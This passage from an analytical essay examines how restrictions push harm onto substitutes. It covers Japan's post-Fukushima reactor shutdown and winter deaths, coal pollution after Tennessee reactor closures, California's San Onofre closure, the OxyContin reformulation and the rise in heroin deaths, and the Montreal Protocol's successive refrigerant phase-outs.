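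Finally, they tested whether cold weather was more deadly when electricity cost more. For each hour below freezing, a 10 percent price increase added about 0.01 percent to the monthly death rate, roughly a third of the usual effect of such an hour. From this they calculated that higher prices caused 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. Extrapolated to the whole country, the figure is more than 4,500.

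The d × r formula leaves these deaths out, because they come from electricity that people stopped using and not from a substitute.

### How reliable the Japanese estimate is

The evidence is weakest for temperatures between 0 and 4°C. Such cold also raises the death rate, and people need heating then, so higher prices should make it deadlier too. Neidell and colleagues instead estimated a negative effect, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and left it out of the death count. But the cities had about five times as many hours in this range as below freezing, so the two point estimates together imply that higher prices slightly reduced deaths. The margin of error also allows a substantial increase, so the total of 1,280 is much less certain than it looks.

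Another concern is that Sapporo, on the northern island of Hokkaido, accounts for about 60 percent of the sample's population-weighted exposure to freezing temperatures. It has only about 1.9 million of the 35 million people in the sample, but it averages around 2,000 freezing hours a year, compared with 43 in the cities of the Tokyo region. Kerosene and gas stoves are more common in Sapporo, so electricity prices should matter less there. The economists still found an effect below freezing when they excluded Hokkaido, but a large part of the death count depends on applying the average result to Sapporo. The 21 cities also shared only seven regional price histories, so the analysis has fewer independent comparisons than cities.

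The price figures could bias the count in either direction. Each year's deaths are based only on that year's price increase, an average of 5.8 percent, rather than the full increase since 2010, which would make the count too low. The count could also be too high, because the calculation attributes the whole increase to the nuclear shutdown. Prices also rose by about 15 percent in Chugoku and Okinawa, which had almost no nuclear power to lose, and oil passed $100 a barrel in 2012, so some of the increase in Tokyo and Kansai would have happened without the shutdown.

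Using less electricity can also cause deaths when people do so for reasons other than price. After the accident, the government urged people to use less power, with targets that differed between regions and over time. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) used those differences to estimate the effect of the campaigns. It found that deaths increased, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. It also concluded that non-financial incentives explain most of the drop in electricity use.

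On this evidence, high prices could still have caused some winter deaths, but they explain less of the overall drop. Neidell and colleagues allowed for a lasting change in each city's habits after March 2011 when they estimated electricity use, but a campaign that became stricter at certain times of year could still have affected their results. The distinction between prices and campaigns matters less for judging the shutdown as a whole, because the loss of the reactors contributed to both.

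### The comparison with the accident

The 2019 paper concluded that ending nuclear production "has contributed to more deaths than the accident itself". It counted no deaths as directly attributable to radiation, although Japan's health ministry had accepted in 2018 that radiation caused a plant worker's fatal lung cancer. It cited a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation. The newspaper *Tokyo Shimbun* had gathered local figures showing 1,232 deaths from the evacuation by March 2015. These two figures add up to 1,362 deaths, slightly more than the 1,280 deaths from higher prices estimated for the 21 cities. Estimated deaths from higher prices clearly exceed the accident's total only when extrapolated to the whole country.

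Even if the national figure is right, the comparison does not show whether closing the other reactors was the right decision, because closing them could only prevent future accidents. To offset 4,500 deaths, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years. That is a much better argument against the shutdown, although it leaves out an accident's other harms. It also leaves out air pollution from the replacement fuels, which would make the shutdown look worse.

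The framing of the research changed more than once. An earlier version had the neutral title *Extreme Weather Events, Mortality, and Energy Prices*. The October 2019 version criticized the precautionary principle, the idea that an activity should not go ahead while its dangers are poorly understood, and claimed that applying it had done more harm than good. The abstract of the journal article, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), still links higher prices to deaths in very cold weather but no longer compares those deaths with deaths from the accident. It presents the result as evidence of a health benefit from nuclear power.

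### Tennessee: stable rates and dirtier air

TVA's coal plants could generate more electricity when its reactors closed in 1985. The reactors had been producing about 1,800 gigawatt-hours a month. Severnini estimated that the Paradise coal plant raised its monthly output by 431 gigawatt-hours, or about 90 percent, and the Cumberland plant by 302, or nearly 50 percent. Over the year, TVA's coal plants generated 74 billion kilowatt-hours, although TVA had budgeted and staffed them for 65 billion.

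Customers saw little of this in their bills. Residential rates were stable in 1985 for the third straight year, then rose by about 6 percent the next year. The price TVA paid for coal, adjusted for quality, fell by about 11.5 percent after the shutdown. Unlike in Japan, the most visible harm was therefore to people who lived near a plant, however much electricity they used.

When Severnini's final version came out in *Nature Energy* in 2017, Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns* reported the drop in birth weight as both 134 grams and 5.4 percent, but 134 grams is only 4.1 percent of the average birth weight before the shutdown. In the working paper, the 5.4 percent figure comes from a separate calculation using the logarithm of birth weight, in which differences among very small babies count for more.

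Babies can weigh less at birth because they grow more slowly or because they are born earlier. Pregnancies were about four days shorter. When Severnini compared babies born after the same length of pregnancy, the difference in weight fell to about 87 grams, so slower growth explains roughly two thirds of the loss.

The size of the effect is hard to reconcile with other research. Severnini's results imply that birth weight falls by about 11 grams for each additional microgram of airborne particles per cubic meter, or 110 grams for a 10-microgram increase. A review of earlier studies found that an increase of that size reduced birth weight by 8.4 grams for particles smaller than 10 micrometers across and by 11.7 grams for those smaller than 2.5.

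The monitors in Tennessee measured particles of all sizes, so Severnini converted the review's results before comparing them with his own. He got 17.5 and 42 grams, and therefore described his estimate as at least twice as large. But the working paper's conversion appears to go the wrong way. Small particles are only part of the total, so a 10-microgram increase in all particles includes at most 10 micrograms of small ones. The expected loss should therefore be no more than about 12 grams, which makes his estimate at least nine times as large as the review's.

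Coal pollution may still have harmed these babies. Power plants emit other pollutants, and the 1985 shutdown may also have increased sulfur dioxide near Paradise. But sulfur dioxide rose more around coal plants whose output had barely changed, so it is not a simple explanation. The 134-gram figure is therefore weak evidence of how harmful the coal was.

### California: gas fills the gap

The San Onofre plant, between Los Angeles and San Diego, produced about 8 percent of California's electricity. On January 31, 2012, operators found a small leak in a steam generator and shut down one of the plant's two reactors. The other was already off for refueling. Thousands of tubes in the steam generators were wearing out early, and neither reactor ran again. The operator, Southern California Edison, retired the plant in June 2013.

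A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading about what replaced the lost nuclear power. Between 2011 and 2012, California's nuclear output fell by 1.5 million megawatt-hours a month while gas output rose by 2.6 million, about 170 percent of the loss. But 2012 was also a dry year, and hydroelectric output fell by almost 1.3 million megawatt-hours a month.

Davis and Hausman (2016), in *Market Impacts of a Nuclear Power Plant Closure*, avoided this problem by looking at how individual generators respond to demand from hour to hour. Cheap generators run most of the time, while expensive ones start up only when demand is high. The economists grouped the hours before the closure by the total power California's large gas-fired generators had to supply, and calculated the average output of each of 184 units at each level. Without San Onofre, these units had to supply 2,150 megawatts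 more, so the economists predicted that each would produce as much as it had before the closure when the total was 2,150 megawatts higher.

They found that gas plants within the state replaced most of the lost power. Imports from other states replaced about a quarter of it on average but less than 1 percent in the hours of highest demand. In those hours, power lines from the north could not carry enough electricity, and plants in Southern California replaced as much as 75 percent of the lost power, sometimes at a higher cost than idle plants farther north would have.

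Two southern plants, Alamitos and Redondo, ran much less than the model predicted when demand was high. Federal regulators had alleged market manipulation at these same plants, and JP Morgan paid more than $400 million in fines over the allegations. This is some evidence that the model's predictions can be used to tell unusual operation from ordinary operation.

The closure of San Onofre increased generation costs by $350 million in the first twelve months. The May 2015 version of the paper also gives an average increase of almost $68,000 an hour, or nearly $600 million over a year. The figures are consistent if the lower one subtracts the fuel and other running costs saved by closing the plant, which would be about $230 million under the economists' assumptions.

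Wholesale electricity prices rose by $6 to $9 per megawatt-hour after the closure, according to *Electricity-market price and nuclear power plant shutdown*, a separate analysis of hourly prices. The increase was noticeable in a market where prices then averaged about $32, but it was only a few percent of what California households pay for electricity. Japanese households faced a much larger increase.

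Keeping San Onofre open and staffed had cost roughly $350 million a year, so closing it probably made financial sense for its owners. The gas plants that replaced it emitted an additional 9 million tons of carbon dioxide in the first year. Davis and Hausman valued the damage from those emissions at almost $320 million, but the owners had little reason to take it into account. Judging by the German estimates, the gas plants probably did much less damage to local health than coal plants would have.

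### Reactors that were never built

A nuclear accident can also prevent new reactors from being built. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang find that the slowdown in reactor construction after the 1986 Chernobyl accident was concentrated in democracies. They estimate that the resulting air pollution caused the loss of a very large number of years of life.

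Such an estimate requires assumptions about how many reactors countries would otherwise have built, how long those reactors would have run, which fuels they would have replaced, and how much pollution those fuels would have caused. Errors in these assumptions multiply, so if each of the four could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the final estimate could be off by a factor of five.

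The accident's effect on construction also becomes harder to separate from other influences as time passes. American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s, years before Chernobyl. Electricity demand in the United States grew by almost 4 percent a year between 1970 and 1990 but by less than 1 percent a year between 2000 and 2014. A forecast made in 2000 that assumed a return to the earlier rate would have overestimated demand in 2014 by about half, and therefore the need for new plants. American gas prices fell by half between 2007 and 2013, which made even existing reactors less profitable.

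Most of these things barely change over a few hours. The power plants are the same, and their owners have already shown how they respond to higher demand. Davis and Hausman had more than 15,000 hours of data from before San Onofre closed. They could also repeat the analysis for six other years, as if the plant had closed then, to see how often their method produced a false result. Some of these tests showed effects of a similar size, mostly because individual plants had long outages, so even a one-year comparison needs care. Nobody can run similar tests for the decades since 1986.

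Reactors that were never built may account for more harm than all the early closures combined, because each could have run for decades. In countries where the main alternative was coal, it is fairly clear that forgoing nuclear power increased harm, but the size of the effect remains highly uncertain.

### Restarting the reactors

Japan first restarted a reactor under its new safety rules in August 2015, on the southern island of Kyushu. By the end of 2025, utilities had restarted 14 reactors. Tokyo Electric, which owns Fukushima Daiichi, restarted another in January 2026 at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the company's first since the accident.

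If the shutdown led to deaths by making heating more expensive, the restarts should have prevented some deaths. No one appears to have published an estimate of this effect. Utilities in Kansai and Kyushu operate 11 of the first 14 reactors to restart, so researchers could compare changes in winter deaths there with changes in the Tokyo region, which had no restarts until 2026.

Results for the restarts would be harder to interpret than those for the shutdown. The restarts have been spread over more than a decade, and households have been able to choose their electricity supplier since April 2016, so prices now depend on competition as well as fuel costs. Some families also bought more efficient heaters and air conditioners after 2011, which will keep protecting them whatever happens to prices. The restarts may therefore prevent fewer deaths than the shutdown caused.

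The reactor restarts in the Tennessee Valley offer a simpler test of the pollution effect. TVA restarted the Sequoyah plant in November 1988, after about three years, while Browns Ferry stayed closed for about five. If coal pollution explains the lower birth weights near the Paradise coal plant, birth weights should have recovered as the plant reduced its output. Severnini's main comparison ends eighteen months after the shutdown, too early to show whether they did.

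## The 2010 reformulation of OxyContin and the move to heroin

In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, redesigned the pill to make it harder to misuse. Each person misusing it then had to choose what to do next, and one close substitute was heroin, which no regulator inspects. When a reactor closed, by contrast, utilities and grid operators chose what replaced it, and their customers used the same electricity as before.

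Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin in 1996. Its active ingredient is oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine. Because the pill releases the drug over twelve hours, it can hold 10 to 80 milligrams, far more than the 2.5 to 10 in Percocet, an immediate-release oxycodone pill. Crushing the pill made the whole dose available at once. People snorted or injected the crushed pills for a stronger high, at a greater risk of addiction and fatal overdose.

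The new pill was hard to crush and turned gummy rather than into powder. Purdue stopped shipping the old version on August 5, 2010, without public notice, and began shipping only the new one four days later. The price barely changed, and patients who swallowed the pill as directed got the same pain relief, so the change had little effect on legitimate users. The new design could not stop anyone from swallowing too many pills, and some people found ways around it.

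Many people dependent on opioids could not simply quit, because stopping made them ill. Heroin has similar effects and was often cheaper. A gram of pure heroin cost less than $500 in 2012, down from more than $3,000 in 1981 after adjusting for inflation. Dealers had also spread from the big cities into suburbs and rural areas, where some delivered to customers' homes.

### Comparing states with more and less misuse

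The new pill reached every state at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. In a national survey of people aged 12 and over, the average share who reported using OxyContin non-medically in the past year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island between 2004 and 2009. If the new pill pushed people toward heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where misuse had been most common.

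Before 2010, heroin death rates were about the same in states with high and low OxyContin misuse and followed the same trend, which makes comparing these states after the reformulation more credible. After the reformulation, OxyContin misuse fell by nearly half in the quarter of states where it had been highest and rose slightly in the quarter where it had been lowest. Heroin deaths began to rise faster in the high-misuse states in 2011, and the gap kept widening through 2013.

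The table shows the estimated change in deaths by 2013 for each additional percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse. One point is a large difference, since the national average was 0.57 percent. A death that involved two drugs can appear in two rows.

| Deaths involving | Change per 100,000 people | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin | +2.5 | +0.4 to +4.6 |
| Oxycodone and similar painkillers | −2.4 | −5.7 to +0.9 |
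| Synthetic opioids such as fentanyl | +0.6 | 0 to +1.3 |
| Any drug | +1.3 | −4.2 to +6.9 |

States with more earlier misuse also saw larger falls in misuse, by about 0.8 percentage points for each additional point of earlier misuse. Heroin deaths rose by 2.5 per 100,000 for each additional point, and dividing this by 0.8 gives the study's main result, that heroin deaths rose by 3.1 per 100,000 for each percentage point fall in OxyContin misuse. The 0.8 comes from a comparison with 2008 and 2009, when misuse in these states was unusually high. Compared with earlier years, the fall was only 0.4 points, which would double the result to about 6 deaths per 100,000.

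Alpert and colleagues also calculated how heroin deaths would have changed in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and concluded that the reformulation explains as much as 80 percent of the national increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. This figure is less certain than their comparison of actual states because no state was free of OxyContin misuse.

### The month heroin deaths turned upward

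Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked for the month when the trend in heroin deaths changed most clearly. For each month from 2009 to 2011, they fitted one curve to the monthly deaths before it and another to the deaths after it. The clearest break between the two curves was in September 2010, the month after Purdue switched to the reformulated pills. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks showed a significant downward break that quarter, so a general change in how doctors prescribed opioids is an unlikely explanation.

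The economists then divided the states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been above or below the median before the reformulation. They used these earlier heroin deaths as a rough measure of how easy heroin was to find. Heroin deaths rose most in the states that had been above the median on both measures. The monthly death rate there was rising fast enough to double in about a year and a half.

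### Did total deaths change?

Evans and colleagues found no clear break in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids. They write in their abstract that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death", but in the body of the paper they make only the weaker claim that the data cannot rule out one-for-one replacement.

The results also differed between states. After the reformulation, combined deaths grew more slowly in three of the four groups of states and slightly faster in the fourth, where both oxycodone and heroin had been common. Among states with high oxycodone use, the difference between those with plenty of heroin and those with little was statistically significant. The new pill may therefore have saved lives where heroin was scarce, but this result is weaker when the analysis includes 2013 and 2014.

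Alpert and colleagues also concluded that the reformulation moved deaths from one drug to another without reducing the total, but their estimate for all overdoses is too imprecise to establish this. For a state with average misuse, the range in the table runs from a fall of about 2.4 deaths per 100,000 to a rise of about 3.9. The overdose rate before the change was about 13, so the reformulation could have reduced overdose deaths by almost a fifth or increased them by nearly a third. The evidence that heroin deaths rose is much stronger than the evidence that the reformulation had no net benefit.

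### How many switched, and how much worse heroin was

The most direct evidence on the displacement share comes from Cicero and Ellis's survey of people in drug treatment, which both teams of economists cite. A third of the OxyContin users replaced it with other drugs, and 70 percent of that third, or 23 percent of all the OxyContin users, chose heroin. Another 3 percent stopped taking drugs. The rest presumably kept misusing OxyContin in some form, so their use does not count as lost activity. Since 23 of the 36 percent who gave up OxyContin went to heroin, the displacement share is about 0.64 and the break-even hazard ratio is about 1.6.

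The survey was small, with 153 respondents by one account and 244 by the other. People in treatment are also probably more dependent than most people who misuse painkillers. In a national household survey from late 2010 to 2014, fewer than 1 percent of people who had recently misused any painkiller reported ever using heroin. Among everyone who gave up OxyContin, the share who switched to heroin was probably below 0.64. If it was 0.2, heroin would have had to be five times as deadly as OxyContin for the reformulation to backfire.

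The death records can be used to check the survey result. One percentage point of the population is 1,000 people in every 100,000, so 3.1 more heroin deaths per point means about 3 deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin. That number is the share who switched to heroin multiplied by their yearly risk of dying. Evans and colleagues put the risk for heroin users at 0.5 percent a year, which implies about 62 percent switched, close to the survey result. But if inexperienced users died at 2 percent a year, only 16 percent would have had to switch. Alpert and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish many people switching at a moderate risk from a few switching at a high one.

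The hazard ratio is just as uncertain. About 0.15 percent of people who misused any painkiller died of opioid overdoses each year, according to Evans and colleagues, which would make heroin 3.3 times as deadly. With a displacement share near 0.6, that ratio would have doubled deaths among people who gave up OxyContin. But many of them had been snorting or injecting a strong drug and were probably in more danger than the average painkiller misuser. If they had already been dying at 0.3 percent a year, the hazard ratio would be about 1.7 and deaths would have stayed about the same.

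The deaths data show only the product of the displacement share and the hazard ratio, not their separate values. That product was somewhere around 1 in the first three years, with a wide margin of error. The survey gives a rough displacement share for heavily dependent users, which is enough to calculate the break-even ratio.

### Was heroin spreading anyway?

Heroin deaths began rising sharply in September 2010, and they rose fastest in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Compton, Jones and Baldwin argued in a 2016 review that neither the new pill nor other opioid policies were the main cause of the heroin epidemic, because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Deaths had been rising slowly since 2007, and Mexican suppliers had been expanding for years, but this gradual expansion does not explain the sudden change in 2010 or the differences between states. Alpert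 and colleagues found that changes in heroin prices were unrelated to earlier OxyContin misuse. The misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths.

The growing heroin supply and the reformulated pill could easily have worked together. The reformulation gave people a reason to switch from OxyContin, and cheap heroin was available as a replacement, so there may be no single correct percentage of the deaths to attribute to each.

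The effect of the reformulation is harder to separate from that of Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that prescribed and sold opioids on the spot, often to people from other states. In 2009 a quarter of the oxycodone shipped in the country went to Florida, much of it to these clinics. The state began closing them at about the time Purdue changed its pill, but the strongest measures came in the second half of 2011, too late to explain the initial upturn in heroin deaths. However, in the states that probably relied on these clinics, the most likely date for the break in heroin deaths was October 2011, just as the last measures took effect. Evans and colleagues estimate that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in those states. Heroin deaths also rose 3.5-fold by the end of 2014 in states with little connection to Florida, and Alpert and colleagues found a similar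 but less precise effect using western states alone.

Neither team separated out Opana ER, another long-acting opioid and a close substitute for OxyContin. Some of what they attribute to OxyContin may have depended on what happened to Opana ER.

### Existing users and new ones

The strongest argument for the reformulation concerns people who had not yet started misusing opioids. Someone already dependent in August 2010 had an urgent reason to find a replacement, but a teenager who later came across the new pills in a medicine cabinet would find them less rewarding to experiment with and might never become dependent. The harm to existing users would then come first, and the benefit would build over many years as fewer people became dependent.

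In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2020) looked for this benefit by extending the comparison between states to 2017, but found the opposite. Heroin deaths kept rising faster in high-misuse states until 2016. Deaths from synthetic opioids also rose faster there from 2013, mainly because of illegally made fentanyl, which is about 50 times as strong as heroin. Among cocaine deaths, only those that also involved synthetic opioids followed this pattern. Powell and Pacula think the new demand for heroin encouraged dealers to stretch their supply with cheap fentanyl, which then spread into other drugs.

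By their estimate, the reformulation raised the national overdose rate by 1.7 deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and by 11.6 in 2017. The 2017 increase amounts to about 38,000 deaths, more than half of that year's fatal overdoses. The hazard ratio therefore changed over time. People who moved to heroin in 2010 were buying a much deadlier product a few years later, and so were cocaine users who may never have taken OxyContin.

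The estimate for 2017 is also the least reliable. Like the earlier 80 percent figure, it is for a hypothetical country with no OxyContin misuse, and it implies that overdose deaths would have fallen gradually after 2010. Powell and Pacula accept that this implied decline may come from extrapolating too far. Regional differences in heroin could also have affected where fentanyl deaths rose. Heroin was traditionally a white powder east of the Mississippi and mostly black tar to the west, and if dealers found it easier to mix fentanyl into powder, deaths would have risen faster in the east regardless of OxyContin. The study's additional checks cover population size, age, race and immigration, but not the type of heroin on sale.

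Powell and Pacula looked at first-time treatment admissions to see whether fewer people were becoming dependent. These admissions also rose faster in high-misuse states, for heroin and for opioids as a whole. That is evidence against an early benefit, but it does not rule out a later one, because people often enter treatment years after they start using opioids. Fatal heroin overdoses happen, on average, five to ten years after first use, so many of the people who died of one in 2017 could have been misusing OxyContin before the 2010 reformulation.

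Evans and colleagues roughly estimated that the reformulation might eventually prevent 120 opioid and heroin deaths a year. They assumed, among other things, that painkiller misuse had fallen by 17 percent between 2010 and 2014. It is unclear how they got such a low number from their assumptions. About 10.3 million people misused painkillers in 2014, so a 17 percent fall means roughly 2 million fewer people misusing them. At a death rate of 0.15 percent a year, that would prevent about 3,000 deaths a year, before subtracting deaths among those who moved to heroin. The long-run benefit could therefore be considerably larger than 120 deaths a year, though even 3,000 is small compared with the harm that Powell and Pacula attribute to the reformulation by 2017.

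### The regulator's response

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the new pill in April 2010. In April 2013 it designated the pill "abuse-deterrent", making it the first drug to receive that status. The FDA then encouraged other companies to develop similar products. By 2016, five opioids with such designs were on the market, and five states had passed laws requiring insurers to cover them.

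Evans and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the FDA acknowledged that abuse-deterrent designs do not stop all abuse, but that there was much less recognition that people switch to other drugs. An agency that measures only misuse of the pill itself, and not heroin deaths, would count the reformulation as a success, since OxyContin misuse fell by about 40 percent.

### Why the pull toward heroin was so strong

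Dependence made it hard for people to stop using opioids when the pill changed, and an established heroin trade was ready to supply them. Combined deaths grew more slowly where heroin was scarce, which suggests that supply mattered a great deal. Policymakers could not easily have changed the heroin supply in 2010, but they could have reduced demand. Purdue changed the pill without warning, and nobody offered treatment along with it. Alpert and colleagues suggest that medication for opioid addiction might have worked better than restricting one drug, because it reduces the need for any substitute. In 2016, six years after the reformulation, Congress passed two laws that put substantial new money into prevention and treatment.

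## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), most users switched to safer substitutes, whereas people who gave up OxyContin could find a more dangerous drug already on sale. When the CFC substitutes proved harmful, governments restricted them too.

Manufacturers used CFCs as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners, as propellants in spray cans and to make insulating foam. CFCs are stable enough to survive the slow rise to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart. The freed chlorine then interacts with cloud particles over Antarctica and destroys ozone (NOAA, 2026). A chlorine atom survives the reaction, so it can destroy many more ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

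Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits how much of each listed chemical a country may produce and consume. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials can check it at factories and borders without monitoring individual users. The first version required only partial cuts in CFCs. Later revisions required a full phase-out and added other chemicals, with more time for developing countries. Countries have now phased out about 99 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances.

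### From CFCs to HCFCs to HFCs

Many CFC users first switched to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). HCFCs also contain chlorine, but their hydrogen makes them less stable, so most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. They served as a temporary substitute that did less damage to the ozone layer but still did some, and the protocol's members scheduled a phase-out for them as well.

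Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which came next, contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, parties to the protocol met in Rwanda and adopted the Kigali Amendment, which commits countries to cut HFC consumption by 80 percent by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). By September 2026, 174 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc*.

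Vietnam joined the Montreal Protocol in 1994, has since eliminated CFCs, and is now reducing two of their substitutes, HCFCs and HFCs, at the same time. *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (VietnamPlus, 2026) cites an estimate that the country's equipment held about 49,000 tonnes of these two substitutes in 2024, enough to warm the climate as much as 85 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if it all escaped. That is about 1,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of refrigerant.

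### Two harms and two hazard ratios

Scientists score these chemicals on two scales. Ozone depletion potential compares how much ozone a kilogram of a chemical destroys with how much a kilogram of CFC-11, a common CFC, destroys. CFC-11 therefore scores 1, and HFCs score 0. Global warming potential compares the warming caused by a kilogram of a gas, usually over 100 years, with that caused by a kilogram of carbon dioxide. HFC-23, the most potent HFC, scores 14,800, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

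A substitute therefore has one hazard ratio for ozone and another for climate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kilogram of a CFC does 10 units of ozone damage and 10 units of warming, a kilogram of an HCFC does 1 and 2, and a kilogram of an HFC does 0 and 3. The ratios are then:

| Switch | Hazard ratio for ozone | Hazard ratio for climate |
|---|---|---|
| CFC to HCFC | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| CFC to HFC | 0 | 0.3 |
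| HCFC to HFC | 0 | 1.5 |

In this example, switching from the CFC to either the HCFC or the HFC reduces both ozone damage and warming, even if every user switches. Switching from the HCFC to the HFC reduces ozone damage by one unit per kilogram but adds one unit of warming. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a unit of each harm matters, which neither scale measures.

A kilogram is also an imperfect measure of refrigerant use. People want a cold room, and an air conditioner with a cleaner refrigerant can still do more harm if it needs more refrigerant or more electricity. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that KT Press cites, expects the Kigali Amendment to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, and close to 1°C if cooling equipment also becomes more efficient.

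Most ozone-depleting substances are also greenhouse gases, so the original phase-out helped the climate even though HFCs replaced some of them. According to estimates from an analysis summarized by IISD, the protocol's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, and the Kigali Amendment will avoid another 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100. Without limits, HFCs might therefore have canceled roughly a third to a half of the climate benefit. This comparison is rough because the two estimates run to different years. It probably also overstates the effect of replacing CFCs with HFCs, because much of the growth in HFCs comes from people who are buying their first air conditioner and never used CFCs.

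### How the treaty limited displacement

A ban in one country can move production to another. To counter this, the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The original wording of *Article 4*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Members also had to list products containing those chemicals, such as refrigerators. Those that did not formally object to the list then had to ban imports of the listed products from non-members. A country that refused to join could still make CFCs, but it would lose most of its export market as membership grew. Later amendments extended the import bans to newly listed chemicals.

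The trade limits probably helped to bring countries in, but it is hard to say by how much, since joining also brought money and more time to comply. Every country eventually joined, so the limits now matter mainly for the amendments.

Through the Multilateral Fund, richer members pay for developing countries to convert factories, train technicians and set up licensing systems. Without this funding, a poorer country would have good reason to keep using the cheapest chemical available. By November 2026 the fund had approved at least 91 national plans for the first stage of HFC cuts, according to KT Press' *Rwanda PM* (2026).

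The fund is shrinking. It received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, and the EIA estimated that it would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the next three years. VietnamPlus reports that members agreed on $695 million at their November 2026 meeting. That is 28 percent less than for 2024–2026. The EIA advocates higher spending, but cooling demand is growing fastest in the countries that depend on the fund. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* describes a 2020 study that found companies dumping inefficient air conditioners with obsolete refrigerants in ten African markets.

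The protocol also requires scientific assessments at least every four years, and separate panels advise members on technology and costs. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that one of these panels presented its first estimate of the fund's needs at a meeting that month. Regular review allowed members to treat HCFCs as a temporary answer. They could accept a substitute that was only somewhat better because they had a way to restrict it later.

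The most important feature of the Montreal Protocol was probably its members' authority over the same chemical industry at every step, which they used to regulate two generations of substitutes. The FDA could encourage other drug companies to redesign their pills, but it had no comparable control over heroin.

However, almost thirty years passed between the original treaty and the Kigali Amendment, and by then HFCs were in equipment all over the world. Another round may be coming, as the campaign groups in KBC's report also warn of pollution from PFAS, a class of very persistent chemicals, linked to fluorinated refrigerants.

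### Smuggling, secret production and exempt uses

In the 1990s smugglers brought CFCs into rich countries, where legal supplies were running out but millions of refrigerators and car air conditioners still needed refilling. Factories in developing countries could still make CFCs legally. Recycled CFCs remained legal to trade and are chemically the same as new ones, so smugglers could pass off new CFCs as recycled.

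Smuggling lowers H in the net-harm formula, because the restriction eliminates less use than it appears to. Members responded with a 1997 amendment that made import and export licenses mandatory, as described in the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. The amendment's text, hosted by the University of Oregon, also requires a country that misses its deadline for ending production to stop exporting used and recycled supplies. Illegal trade continues in newer refrigerants, and African governments proposed further measures against it at the November 2026 meeting.

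A more serious breach involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should have been, given that countries were reporting almost no production. This implied that someone was making it without reporting it. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind came from particular directions, and in 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used models of air movement to trace much of the increase in emissions to eastern China. Emissions then fell, and the amount in the atmosphere began to decline faster again.

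The illegal production of CFC-11 is evidence both for and against the Montreal Protocol. The producers operated for several years before anyone located them, and some of the CFC-11 they made is still in old foam in the walls of buildings and will leak out slowly. But scientists could detect the emissions without an informer or an honest declaration from the producers, because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere and showed up in air samples taken thousands of kilometers away.

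Legal emissions may now matter more. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 percent of feedstock production would escape. Negotiators also expected feedstock use to decline.

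Both expectations were wrong. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026) reports the study's findings that feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent now escapes. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what negotiators would have expected from the amount used in 2000. Reimann and colleagues estimate that, at current rates, feedstocks will delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that members discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do.

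HFC-23, a by-product of making one of the common HCFCs, raises a similar problem. Atmospheric measurements imply higher emissions than countries report, and the gas stays in the air for more than two centuries.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

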